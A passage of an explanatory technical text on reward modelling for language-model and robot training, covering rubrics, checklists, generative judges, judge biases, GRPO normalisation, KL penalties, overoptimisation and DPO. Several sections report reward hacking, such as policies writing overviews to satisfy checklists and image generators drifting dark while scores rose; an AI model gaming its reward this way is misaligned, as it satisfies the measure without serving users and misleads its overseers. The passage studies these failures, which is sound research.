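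Descriptions generally led to the best policies in these simulations, but a program supplied the values. A person would first need a way to see what the members of a group have in common. The average of several robot postures may not be a posture the robot can take.

### What the extra detail costs

A label that marks the final answer right or wrong carries at most one bit of information. A label that marks the first mistake in a four-step solution has five possible values, counting "no mistake", so it can carry up to 2.3 bits. The advantage grows with the length of the solution, because almost every long solution contains a mistake, so labeling one "wrong" adds little information.

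Whether step labels take more human work than outcome labels depends on the task. If a program can check the final answer, outcome labels take almost no human work, while Lightman and colleagues needed an average of about 67 human step labels per problem. If no program can check the answer, a person has to read the solution until the first mistake anyway, and recording its location adds little work. Attribute labels add work in either case, since five attributes require five judgements on every pair of clips.

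The developer also has to choose which attributes to ask about before knowing which ones will matter. If annotators have compared a robot's speed, stride and posture, and the trained robot turns out to be too noisy, their labels can't correct this. The developer has to have people judge the clips again for noise, whereas an annotator making a single overall comparison could have taken it into account from the start.

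## Written critiques and rubrics

A written list of criteria is easier to extend than a set of labels. Developers can't use labels on a robot's speed and stride to make it less noisy, but if a chatbot's answers grow too long, they can add "The answer is concise" to the list. A language model, called a judge in this role, can then check every answer against the new criterion without further work from people. Its judgements must be converted into one number per answer before a policy can train on them.

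### Adding up a rubric

Each criterion j in a rubric has a weight wⱼ, and the judge marks it as met (cⱼ = 1) or not met (cⱼ = 0). Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, divide the weight of the criteria that an answer meets by the total weight:

reward = Σⱼ wⱼ cⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 1, an answer that fails only the second gets (5 + 1) / 9, or about 0.67. Dividing by the total weight puts scores from long and short rubrics on the same scale.

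One rubric in the paper covers a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. With the category weights that the researchers used in training, it looks like this:

| Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the total requirement | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
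| Explains why treatment starts with a partial correction | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 |
| Interprets the base deficit | Optional | 0.3 |
| Covers the risks of correcting too fast | Pitfall | 0.9 |

An answer that recommends the wrong dose but meets the other six criteria gets 4.3 / 5.3 = 0.81, even though the question was about the dose. A developer could give no reward unless the answer meets every essential criterion. But a policy that rarely gets the dose right would then learn little from its other improvements.

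The alternative is to show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall rating from 1 to 10, which the developer rescales to between 0 and 1. The judge can then treat a dangerous dose as disqualifying, whatever else the answer gets right. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria and the policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, so this method also takes only 16 judgements per prompt, compared with about 120 when each criterion is marked separately. But nobody can see how the judge weighed the criteria, or change their weights by editing a number.

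Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with both kinds of reward, and the overall rating did better. In a smaller experiment, they trained on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations that doctors wrote rubrics for, and tested on 1,000 others. The rubric rewards here were all overall ratings:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
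| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric from a model that had not seen the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric from doctors | 34.8% |
| Rubric from a model that had seen the reference answer | 35.9% |

The paper describes even the weakest rubric method as significantly better than rating against a reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points. A rubric written without a reference answer and a reference answer used without a rubric each added about 8 points to the plain rating. Using the reference to write the rubric added another 4. The weights may not have helped, since rubrics without the importance labels scored 38.8% in a further test, compared with 37.2% for complete rubrics.

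In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the test answers, so a policy that had learned to match its particular biases would also have scored higher on the test. This is less of a concern for the gains of up to 7% over plain ratings on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. None of the baselines was a reward model trained on preferences, so the study doesn't show whether rubrics work better than preference comparisons.

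Rubrics are also useful where a program can check the final answer, because a solution can reach the right answer through spurious steps. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise such steps in mathematical solutions.

### Checklists that choose between answers

A list of criteria can also supply comparisons. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each of 130,000 user instructions. A 72-billion-parameter judge model rated two answers to each instruction from 0 to 100 on every question, and the researchers averaged 25 ratings to reduce noise. When a program could check an item exactly, such as whether a text contains a certain word, they averaged the program's result with the judge's.

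The answer with the higher weighted average became the winner of a preference pair. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter policy directly, without a separate reward model. They repeated the procedure with winners chosen by two existing reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and by the same judge without a checklist:

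| Source of the preferences | FollowBench | InFoBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 33.5 |
| Judge without a checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 28.8 |
| Skywork | 69.5 | 82.0 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 70.4 | 83.5 | 37.6 |
| Checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 36.2 |

FollowBench and InFoBench use instructions with several explicit requirements, while AlpacaEval uses general requests. The comparison that uses the same judge for both methods is the clearest, because the checklist accounts for most of the difference between them. In one of the paper's examples, the judge rated two Spanish translations of a greeting, one correct and the other a string of fragments in several languages. It gave both 100 without a checklist, but with one it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the fragments 0.

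These results don't fully support the paper's title. Skywork did far better on AlpacaEval, and both reward models were trained on other data, so their worse results elsewhere don't show that trained reward models are generally weaker. The checklists also took a lot of computation. Judging the answers took 92 hours on an eight-GPU machine, or 40 hours with five ratings per question instead of 25. With five ratings, the policy did about as well on InFoBench but less consistently on FollowBench.

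### Criteria taken from people's comments

Language models wrote most of the rubrics and checklists described so far. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, instead extracted criteria from people's comments on answers in the HelpSteer3 dataset. For example, the comment "Accurate, but it leaves out the delivery time" becomes two labels, "accuracy: yes" and "completeness: no".

A language model extracted the labels and had to quote the words that supported each one. The researchers dropped criteria that an answer only partly met, because comments don't show how fully the answer met them. They kept a criterion only if the other annotators' comments on the same answer contained a similar one. This reduced 1.2 million labels to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those with the same meaning. Three volunteers checked 126 of the labels, and the majority agreed with the model on 88.9% of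 them.

The reward model reads a prompt, an answer and one criterion, and learns to predict "Yes" or "No". The reward is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities:

reward = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 and "No" 0.2, the reward is log 4 ≈ 1.39. A reward of zero means the two answers are equally likely, so unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this reward has a fixed zero point.

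The researchers compared this method with a Bradley-Terry model that started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and learned from preferences between the same answers:

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Yes or no, trained only on "helpfulness" | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Yes or no, trained on many criteria, tested with "accuracy of information" | 81.9 | 70.9 |
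| Yes or no, trained on many criteria, tested with one chosen for each category | 83.6 | 76.3 |

JudgeBench tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The last row has the highest scores, but for those the researchers told the reward model what to look for in each category of test question, and they gave the Bradley-Terry model no such guidance. When the reward model uses one criterion for every category, its lead over Bradley-Terry shrinks from 5.1 to 3.4 points on RM-Bench and from 7.4 to 2.0 on JudgeBench. The reward model also learned from human comments, which contain more information than the choices used to train the Bradley-Terry model. The experiment therefore supports collecting reasons along with preferences, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the reasons and how much from the yes-or-no format.

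### Reward models that write before they score

A reward model with a scalar output computes its score in one pass. A generative reward model writes an assessment first, and each word it writes becomes input for the next, so it can work through a calculation or trace code before it gives a verdict. The verdict may be a rating, a "Yes" or "No", or a choice between two answers.

Human preference labels don't include written assessments, so developers need another way to teach a reward model to write them. One way is to have it imitate a strong language model. The strong model writes assessments of labelled pairs, and the developer keeps those whose verdict matches the person's choice. The reward model then learns to reproduce them with the usual loss for language models, the sum of −log P over every word. Only a few words in a 200-word assessment state the verdict, so most of the loss trains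 the reward model to write like the strong model.

When reinforcement learning trains a reward model to write assessments, the reward depends only on the verdict. Suppose a person preferred answer A to answer B. The reward model writes eight assessments of the pair, six of which end by choosing A. Those six receive a reward of 1 and the other two receive 0, so training makes assessments like the six more likely. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as converting judgement into a verifiable task. A program can check whether the verdict matches the label even when the answers are poems, which no program can grade. However, as with outcome labels on mathematical solutions, an assessment that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason still receives the full reward.

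Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, trained a Bradley-Terry model and a generative model on the same human preferences, using reinforcement learning for the generative one. The first four columns are the categories of RM-Bench:

| Reward model | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 73.6 | 82.7 | 66.1 | 91.4 | 78.5 | 68.9 |
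| Generative | 73.7 | 91.4 | 75.0 | 90.6 | 82.7 | 75.1 |

On RM-Bench, the whole gain came from maths and code, where working through an answer can expose a mistake. Averaging the scores from 32 separate assessments raised the totals further, to 84.0 and 78.6.

The two reward models started from different language models, though. The generative one started from a 49-billion-parameter model already trained in reasoning, after an attempt to use the Bradley-Terry model's starting point failed. Some of the gain in maths and code may come from that earlier training. The choice of data mattered nearly as much as the type of model. Bradley-Terry models trained on selected parts of the dataset reached 82.4 on RM-Bench and 73.7 on JudgeBench, although no single model achieved both scores.

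Reasoning can also make a judge worse at noticing qualities other than correctness. *RLBFF* introduces a test of 487 pairs that covers clarity, repetition and relevance as well as accuracy. Its generative model scored 83.8, while the scalar version trained on the same criteria scored 91.6 and the Bradley-Terry model scored 89.5. The paper suggests that models trained to reason about maths and code focus too much on correctness.

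The same researchers also used the generative model to train a 32-billion-parameter policy, raising its score on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 44.0 to 55.6. Training with the Bradley-Terry model raised the score only to 47.5. The two reward models differ in both their labels and their use of written reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two helped.

A single generative assessment takes more than 100 times as much computation as a scalar score, which becomes a problem when training a policy requires rewards for millions of answers. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) describes hybrids that write a rationale and pass it to a scalar reward model. These hybrids give a continuous score directly, but they still have to generate the rationale.

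### Turning a critique into a preference pair

Developers can also use a critique to train an ordinary reward model without turning it into a list of criteria. Suppose a person writes that answer B is accurate but leaves out the delivery time. A language model receives the prompt, the answer and the critique, and writes a revised answer, B′. The developer adds B and B′ to the training data as a pair, with B′ marked as the better answer. The reward model isn't given the critique, so it can learn about the missing delivery time only from the difference between the two answers.

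Nobody has compared B′ with B here, whereas a person who writes their own correction has at least seen the new version. The label therefore assumes that the language model followed the critique. The model may have ignored the comment, invented a delivery time or rewritten sentences that were fine. The developer can guard against this by turning the critique into a yes-or-no criterion and keeping the pair only if a judge finds that B fails it and B′ meets it. A separate accuracy check would help catch an invented delivery time.

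Researchers who build tests for reward models often damage a good answer instead of improving one. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference*, RM-Bench takes answers from a strong model and inserts errors as small as one wrong word, and people then verify both versions. Gunjal and colleagues tested judges on doctor-approved answers paired with altered copies. Damaging an answer is easier than improving one, so the labels are more reliable. But a reward model trained on these pairs would learn about planted errors, which may differ from the ones the policy makes.

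### Judges that favour a position or a length

A judge that reads two answers together may favour one because of its position. *RLBFF* tested RewardAnything, an 8-billion-parameter generative model, on JudgeBench. The model chose the better answer 77.1% of the time when that answer came first and 65.1% when it came second. It was right in both orders for 62.6% of pairs, so for 14.5% it was right only when the better answer came first, and for 2.5% only when the better answer came second.

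Judging each pair in both orders and discarding contradictory verdicts removes most of this bias, but doubles the number of judgements. Another remedy is to have the judge score each answer separately, so there is no order to favour. Developers can still train such a judge on preference labels by rewarding it when it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Whitehouse and colleagues found that training judges this way reduced position bias.

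Separate scoring doesn't remove a preference for long answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports that a Bradley-Terry model trained on the dataset's English parts chose a short correct answer over a short wrong one 84.6% of the time. When the wrong answer was long, the rate fell to 59.8%. For a model trained on the multilingual part, the rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%, so the bias depended heavily on the training data.

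The policy trained with the English model nevertheless scored higher on Arena Hard than the one trained with the multilingual model (87.0 compared with 69.8). A language model also judges that benchmark, so a shared bias toward long answers may account for part of the difference.

Naming a criterion seems to reduce the influence of style. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer is longer or more elaborately formatted, the yes-or-no model from *RLBFF* scored 80.5 and the Bradley-Terry model 64.2. The Bradley-Terry model led 89.2 to 85.5 on the easy part, where the better answer is longer or more elaborately formatted and a bias towards such answers would help.

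Small judges have a more basic problem, which is that they can do worse than random guessing. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models with at most 8 billion parameters on picking the best of four answers, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The models averaged 17.3% when they rated answers separately, 19.7% when they compared pairs and 21.0% when they ranked all four.

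Gunjal and colleagues found that a rubric helped judges of every size, and small ones the most. In the backward-inference method, which requires no judgement, a model reads only the answer and predicts the instruction that produced it. The reward is based on how many words the predicted and real instructions share. If the prediction has seven words, the real instruction has six and they share four, the reward is 2 × 4 / (7 + 6) = 0.62.

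This raised the average score to 34.5%. Most of the gain came from questions about whether an answer stayed on topic, where the score reached 59.6%. In maths the score was only 27.2%, presumably because one can infer the question about as well from a wrong solution as from a right one.

### Criteria that are easy to satisfy

Training on a checklist pushes a policy toward the easiest way to satisfy it. In early experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer. An overview can touch on every item in a checklist without helping the user. The researchers then added a criterion with the maximum weight to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the request directly, without excess material and in a suitable tone.

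Criteria that name the required content are harder to satisfy superficially. Any paragraph on the subject would satisfy "Discusses the dose", while "Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours" can only be met with the right number. But even an exact check can pass a bad response. In the Spanish example, the program passed both the meaningless string and the real translation, and only the judge told them apart. Programs are better at counting words or letters, which language models often get wrong. On FollowBench, the combination of program and judge scored 75.3, versus 73.8 for the judge alone and 73.6 for programs alone.

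### Rubrics that leave out what matters

A weighted sum includes only the rubric's criteria. If the acidosis answer also recommended a drug the patient should not take, it could still get the full reward of 1, because none of the seven criteria mentions other drugs. A judge giving an overall rating might notice the error, but a rubric can distract it from faults that aren't listed.

A rubric that is the same for every prompt leaves out the most. When Gunjal and colleagues used generic criteria such as "contains correct information", the policy did worse than with rubrics written for each prompt. The reference answers also helped make rubrics more complete, since the rubric's author could see which facts an expert would expect. Criteria about likely mistakes made no difference on HealthBench, where the score was 37.2% with and without them. The researchers suspect that a language model can't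 easily predict which mistakes a policy will make.

Viswanathan and colleagues wrote checklists without having to predict failures in advance. They generated answers of varying quality, then asked a language model to list the ways those answers could fail. Checklists written from the instruction alone tended to repeat it. Policies trained on the checklists from sample answers met every requirement in 75.3% of FollowBench tests, compared with 72.8% for policies trained on the instruction-only checklists.

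Both kinds of checklist start from what the user asked for, which is a poor guide when the right response is to refuse. On the safety questions in RewardBench, the checklist scores picked the better answer 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. A checklist for a dangerous request may list the parts of a helpful reply, so the developer has to add criteria for refusal separately.

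## Using the learned reward in reinforcement learning

A learned reward is a single number, whatever kind of feedback it came from, and that number means little by itself. A score of 1.2 is good if other answers average 0.3 and poor if they average 5. Reinforcement learning algorithms therefore compare the reward with a reference value. The choice of reference differs between algorithms and determines how much an arbitrary level or scale in the scores can harm training.

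### How four algorithms use a score

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the return that the policy will earn. The advantage is the actual return minus this prediction. If the critic predicts 0.3 for a prompt and answer A scores 1.2, A's advantage is 0.9, and training makes A more likely. PPO also clips its updates. Once the probability of an answer has changed by a set fraction, often 20%, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the objective. This limits each update, but many small updates can still add up to a large change in the policy.

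Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the average score in the group replaces the critic's prediction. *MedLoc-R1* (2026), which applies GRPO to medical images, gives the usual formula:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Soft actor-critic (SAC), a common choice for simulated robots, is off-policy, meaning it stores past steps and learns from them many times. Its critic estimates the value Q of each action, and SAC adds a bonus to the reward for acting unpredictably so that the robot keeps exploring. The policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where T is the weight of the bonus. With T = 1, it chooses an action worth 1.2 over one worth 0.4 with a probability of 0.69. Doubling the rewards raises this to 0.83, so larger rewards reduce exploration.

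Implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns offline, from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. It estimates the value V of each state from the better actions in the data, then trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(k(Q − V)), where Q is the action's estimated value. With k = 3, an action whose Q is 0.8 above V gets a weight of 11. If all rewards double, the weight becomes 122, and the policy imitates a much narrower set of actions.

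| Algorithm | Adding a constant to every reward | Doubling every reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Disrupts training until the critic adjusts | Larger updates, unless the software standardises advantages |
| GRPO | No effect | No effect |
| SAC | Raises all values until the critic adjusts | Less exploration, unless T adjusts automatically |
| IQL | Cancels out in Q − V | Stronger preference for the best recorded actions |

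The table assumes that all episodes have the same length and that there is no penalty for changing the policy. If either assumption fails, the level or scale of the reward can matter even for algorithms that it otherwise doesn't affect.

### Standardising scores within a group

Suppose a policy writes four answers to one prompt and the reward model scores them 1.2, 0.4, 0 and −0.4. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.592:

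| Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.52 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| 0 | −0.3 | −0.51 |
| −0.4 | −0.7 | −1.18 |

Adding 5 to every score raises the mean by 5 and leaves the advantages unchanged. GRPO therefore suits Bradley-Terry rewards, whose level is arbitrary for each prompt.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes information about how far apart the scores are. Scores of 0.012, 0.004, 0 and −0.004 give exactly the same advantages, even though the reward model now predicts that people would prefer the first answer to the second only 50.2% of the time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an illusory advantage in *Pref-GRPO*. They trained image generators and found that reward models often gave similar images nearly identical scores. GRPO then magnified the small differences, including any that came from the reward model's biases. With one reward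 model, the scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. With another, the colours became oversaturated.

When GRPO uses groups of two answers, the better answer gets an advantage of 1 and the other gets −1, however far apart their rewards are. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that the reward part of the objective then amounts to a pairwise preference.

The division affects prompts unequally too. When a reward is simply right or wrong and groups are large, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the weight on a small improvement as 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the current success rate. The weight is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 99%, so training gives extra weight to prompts the model nearly always solves, and equally to those it almost never solves. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, but the scale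 of the reward then affects the size of the advantages again. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) notes that the division can make training more stable, and that a group with identical rewards provides no gradient even without it.

### When a constant changes the best behaviour

Comparisons of equal-length segments leave a constant in the per-step reward undetermined. This constant matters when episodes vary in length, and its effect grows with the difference in length. Suppose an agent can finish a task in 10 steps and earn 5, or wander for 100 steps and earn nothing. If the learned reward is too high by 0.1 per step, finishing earns 6 and wandering earns 10.

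Discounting weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. With γ = 0.99, the extra reward still favours the longer episode by about 5.4. An error in the other direction favours ending an episode early, even by failing.

Normalisation, which usually means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, puts the rewards in a range that suits the algorithm's settings, but it can't find their correct level. Setting the average step's reward to zero implies that below-average steps are worse than ending the episode, but the comparisons don't show this. Developers can avoid this problem by fixing the episode length or by collecting feedback that helps determine the level, such as comparisons between whole episodes of different lengths.

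The scale of the reward has little effect in some language-model training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that Adam, the usual training algorithm for neural networks, adjusts its steps to the size of the gradient, which largely cancels a uniform change of scale. After the experiments, they also shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, which made scores from different reward models comparable.

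### Relabelling stored experience

Off-policy methods save training time by reusing old steps, but a learned reward can change after the algorithm stores them. For example, a reward model might give a robot's forward lunge a reward of 0.9 at first, then −0.3 after it is updated with more human comparisons of clips. If half of the stored lunges carry the old reward and half carry the new one, the critic learns an average reward of 0.3, which still favors the lunge.

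Stored rewards become outdated whenever the reward model changes, so the reward of every stored step has to be recomputed. This takes only a pass through the reward network, without new human feedback or interaction with the environment. Any normalisation must also use the new rewards. The critic still needs time to adjust because its estimates reflect the old ones.

PPO and GRPO mostly avoid the problem because they discard each batch of experience after a few updates. Offline methods avoid it because developers usually finish training the reward model first, then use it to label the whole dataset once.

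### The penalty for leaving the starting policy

A reward model is most reliable on answers like those it learned from. When training a language model, developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, π_ref. The objective is:

average reward − κ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers the new policy generates. It is zero when the two policies are identical. The weight κ, which most papers write as β, sets the size of the penalty for moving away from π_ref.

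The best policy under this objective has a simple form, which Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, give as:

π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) × exp(reward / κ)

Suppose the starting policy writes answer A 20% of the time and answer B 80% of the time, and the scores are again 1.2 and 0.4. With κ = 1, the weights are 0.2 × exp(1.2) = 0.664 and 0.8 × exp(0.4) = 1.193, so the best policy writes A 36% of the time. A smaller penalty lets the reward count for more:

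| κ | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.93 |

Doubling both scores has the same effect as halving κ, so the scale of the reward matters for any algorithm with this penalty. A developer who switches to a reward model with a wider range of scores should choose κ again. However, as Lee and colleagues note, adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change the best policy.

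Evidence conflicts on how much the penalty helps. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared it with a bonus that rewards random behaviour without reference to the starting policy. Training with the penalty was stable once tuned, while training with the bonus was fragile and led to severe overoptimisation in a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the true reward was no higher than without it. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. The two findings are compatible if the penalty helps mainly by keeping the policy from moving too far from its starting point.

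### Rewards from a judge that only compares

Some judges read two answers and choose the better one without scoring either. *Pref-GRPO* turns these choices into rewards by having the judge compare every pair of images in a group. An image's reward is its win rate:

win rate = number of wins / (group size − 1)

If the judge ranks four answers consistently, their win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. GRPO converts these into advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Wang, Li and colleagues report that using win rates substantially reduced reward hacking and improved how well images matched their prompts, with an overall gain of 5.84% on a benchmark they built.

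Win rates prevent tiny differences in scores from determining the advantages, but they don't measure the size of differences in quality. Four nearly identical images get the same advantages as four very different ones if the judge ranks them consistently. A judge with a slight but reliable preference for dark images could therefore still train the policy to make them. Allowing ties would help. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, from 6 for a group of 4 to 120 for a group of 16.

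The average win rate in a group is always one half, because every win is another answer's loss. A developer therefore can't use it to track progress and has to compare the policy with a fixed opponent instead. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that training on rewards that depend on the group does not, in general, move the policy towards the maximum of any objective. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a policy that mostly writes A will learn to write C, then B, then A again.

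Their main concern is that subtracting the group average can cancel rewards that encourage variety. Suppose a group consists of two equally good answers, and each earns a bonus for being different from the other. Both rewards equal the group average, so both answers get an advantage of zero, just as two identical answers would. GRPO retains none of the intended weight of such bonuses in groups of two, a third in groups of four and three sevenths in groups of eight.

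The researchers tested this by training a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of human answers to opinion questions. With two samples per question, GRPO made the model converge on the majority answer and raised the error from 0.20 to 0.49. Their alternative, Team-GRPO, which credits each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward, lowered the error to 0.08.

### Crowd labels and offline algorithms in Uni-RLHF

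Yuan and colleagues' platform collects several kinds of feedback, but their large experiments use only comparisons. They trained reward networks on crowd workers' choices, then used the networks to label recorded datasets whose original rewards had been removed. For comparison, a program supplied preferences based on the hand-written reward.

The researchers used two main types of reward network. The plain one scores each step separately, while the transformer reads several steps together and can give more weight to important moments. Besides IQL, they used conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers its value estimates for actions missing from the data, and TD3BC, which penalises departures from the recorded actions. The scores below are averages over groups of tasks, with 0 for random behaviour and 100 for an expert:

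| Algorithm and tasks | Hand-written reward | Program, plain | Program, transformer | Crowd, plain | Crowd, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, locomotion | 81.6 | 73.7 | 69.9 | 73.3 | 69.1 |
| IQL, mazes | 57.2 | 58.9 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 56.1 |
| IQL, robot hand | 59.4 | 53.5 | 55.4 | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| CQL, locomotion | 78.3 | 50.9 | 52.1 | 50.1 | 55.6 |
| CQL, mazes | 50.7 | 29.3 | 45.6 | 37.1 | 50.1 |
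| CQL, robot hand | 2.1 | 42.4 | 41.6 | 40.2 | 42.2 |
| TD3BC, locomotion | 76.5 | 74.8 | 63.3 | 51.9 | 71.8 |
| TD3BC, mazes | 19.3 | 28.4 | 21.6 | 23.8 | 25.4 |
| TD3BC, robot hand | 14.2 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 5.6 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that crowd labels are competitive with the program's labels, but this depends on the reward network. Crowd labels did better in six of the nine rows with the transformer, but in only one with the plain network. The transformer may work better with human judgements because people often base them on a few key moments.

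With crowd labels, the transformer beat the plain network in eight rows. The exception was IQL on locomotion, because of a single hopping task on which the plain network scored 87.1 and the transformer 22.7. Each result averages only three training runs, so one collapsed policy can change a whole row.

IQL was the most dependable algorithm, with the highest average in five of the six comparisons on crowd labels. On the robot hand, CQL did well with learned rewards but, oddly, almost completely failed with the hand-written one. A mismatch between the scale of the hand-written reward and CQL's fixed penalty could explain this, but the study didn't test it. TD3BC's locomotion result with the hand-written reward is also doubtful, because three of the nine scores behind it are identical to IQL's.

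On five Atari games, with 2,000 comparisons each, agents trained with crowd labels always scored higher than those trained with the program's labels, but the difference was large only on Breakout (33.5 compared with 3.0) and Qbert (11,302 compared with 8,171). In three simulated driving tasks, IQL succeeded 71% of the time with crowd labels, 63% with the program's labels and 70% with a hand-written reward that combined eight factors. Crowd labels led to more successes than the hand-written reward only on left turns (70% compared with 53%). The researchers had also tested their instructions and filters on left turns, eventually reaching 98% agreement with expert labels, so the labels for that task may have been unusually good.

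### When higher scores stop meaning better answers

A policy trained against an imperfect reward model usually improves at first. With further training, the reward model's score keeps rising, but true quality levels off or falls. This is called overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements of it in language models. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They could then track both the smaller model's score, which the policy was maximising, and the larger model's "gold" score, which the policy was supposed to improve.

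They described the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. One formula covers choosing the best of n answers, and the other covers reinforcement learning with PPO:

Best of n: gold gain = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers. The gain falls to 0.8 at d = 4. The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

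Random error explains only part of this pattern. If true quality and the reward model's errors are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better than average. Selecting for higher scores then still improves true quality on average, but by less than the scores rise. For the gold score to fall, the reward model must make other kinds of error, such as giving high scores to answers unlike any in its training data.

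Larger reward models and more comparisons made overoptimisation less severe, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Larger policies gained less from training but did not overoptimise more. Reinforcement learning also needed a much larger KL divergence from the initial policy than best-of-n sampling did for a similar gain, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not suit the other.

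These experiments left the effect of the amount of data unclear. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as:

√min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL limit. When K is smaller than log M, the policy can't move far enough to use everything the reward model has learned. Once K exceeds log M, letting the policy move further brings no reliable benefit. Additional comparisons have diminishing returns, since increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. Doubling the data justifies raising the KL limit by about 0.7.

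They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest reward model, trained on error-free labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain and log M explained 99.0%, too close to distinguish in this experiment. The evidence favoured √log M more clearly for the larger reward models. Both formulas fitted far better than growth in proportion to M or √M, so the conclusion about diminishing returns is more secure than the exact formula. The researchers only selected or reweighted answers from the starting policy, and left human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

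### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons in a single stage. It relies on the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty, which also works in reverse. Given a policy, one can calculate the reward for which it would be the best, up to a constant for each prompt:

implicit reward = κ log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer))

DPO puts this implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry loss, where the constant for the prompt cancels out. In the example with κ = 1, the probability of A rose from 0.20 to 0.36 and that of B fell from 0.80 to 0.64. The implicit rewards are 0.58 and −0.22, so the gap is 0.8 and the loss when A is preferred is 0.37, the same as for the original reward model.

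DPO is much simpler than the usual procedure because it doesn't train a reward network or critic, and the policy doesn't have to write new answers during training. But without a separate reward model, the developer can't test the reward before using it, train a second policy with it, or use it to score large numbers of new answers. DPO also learns from a fixed set of pairs, which may never include the mistakes that the policy starts to make as it changes.

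The loss also leaves much of the policy undetermined, because it depends only on the two answers in each pair. Suppose the starting probabilities are 0.20 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.50 for everything else. If training lowers A to 0.15 and B to 0.10, the gap is log(0.75 / 0.33) = 0.81, about as good as before. Yet A, the preferred answer, has become less likely, and the policy now writes something other than A or B 75% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this likelihood displacement and lists it among DPO's failures.

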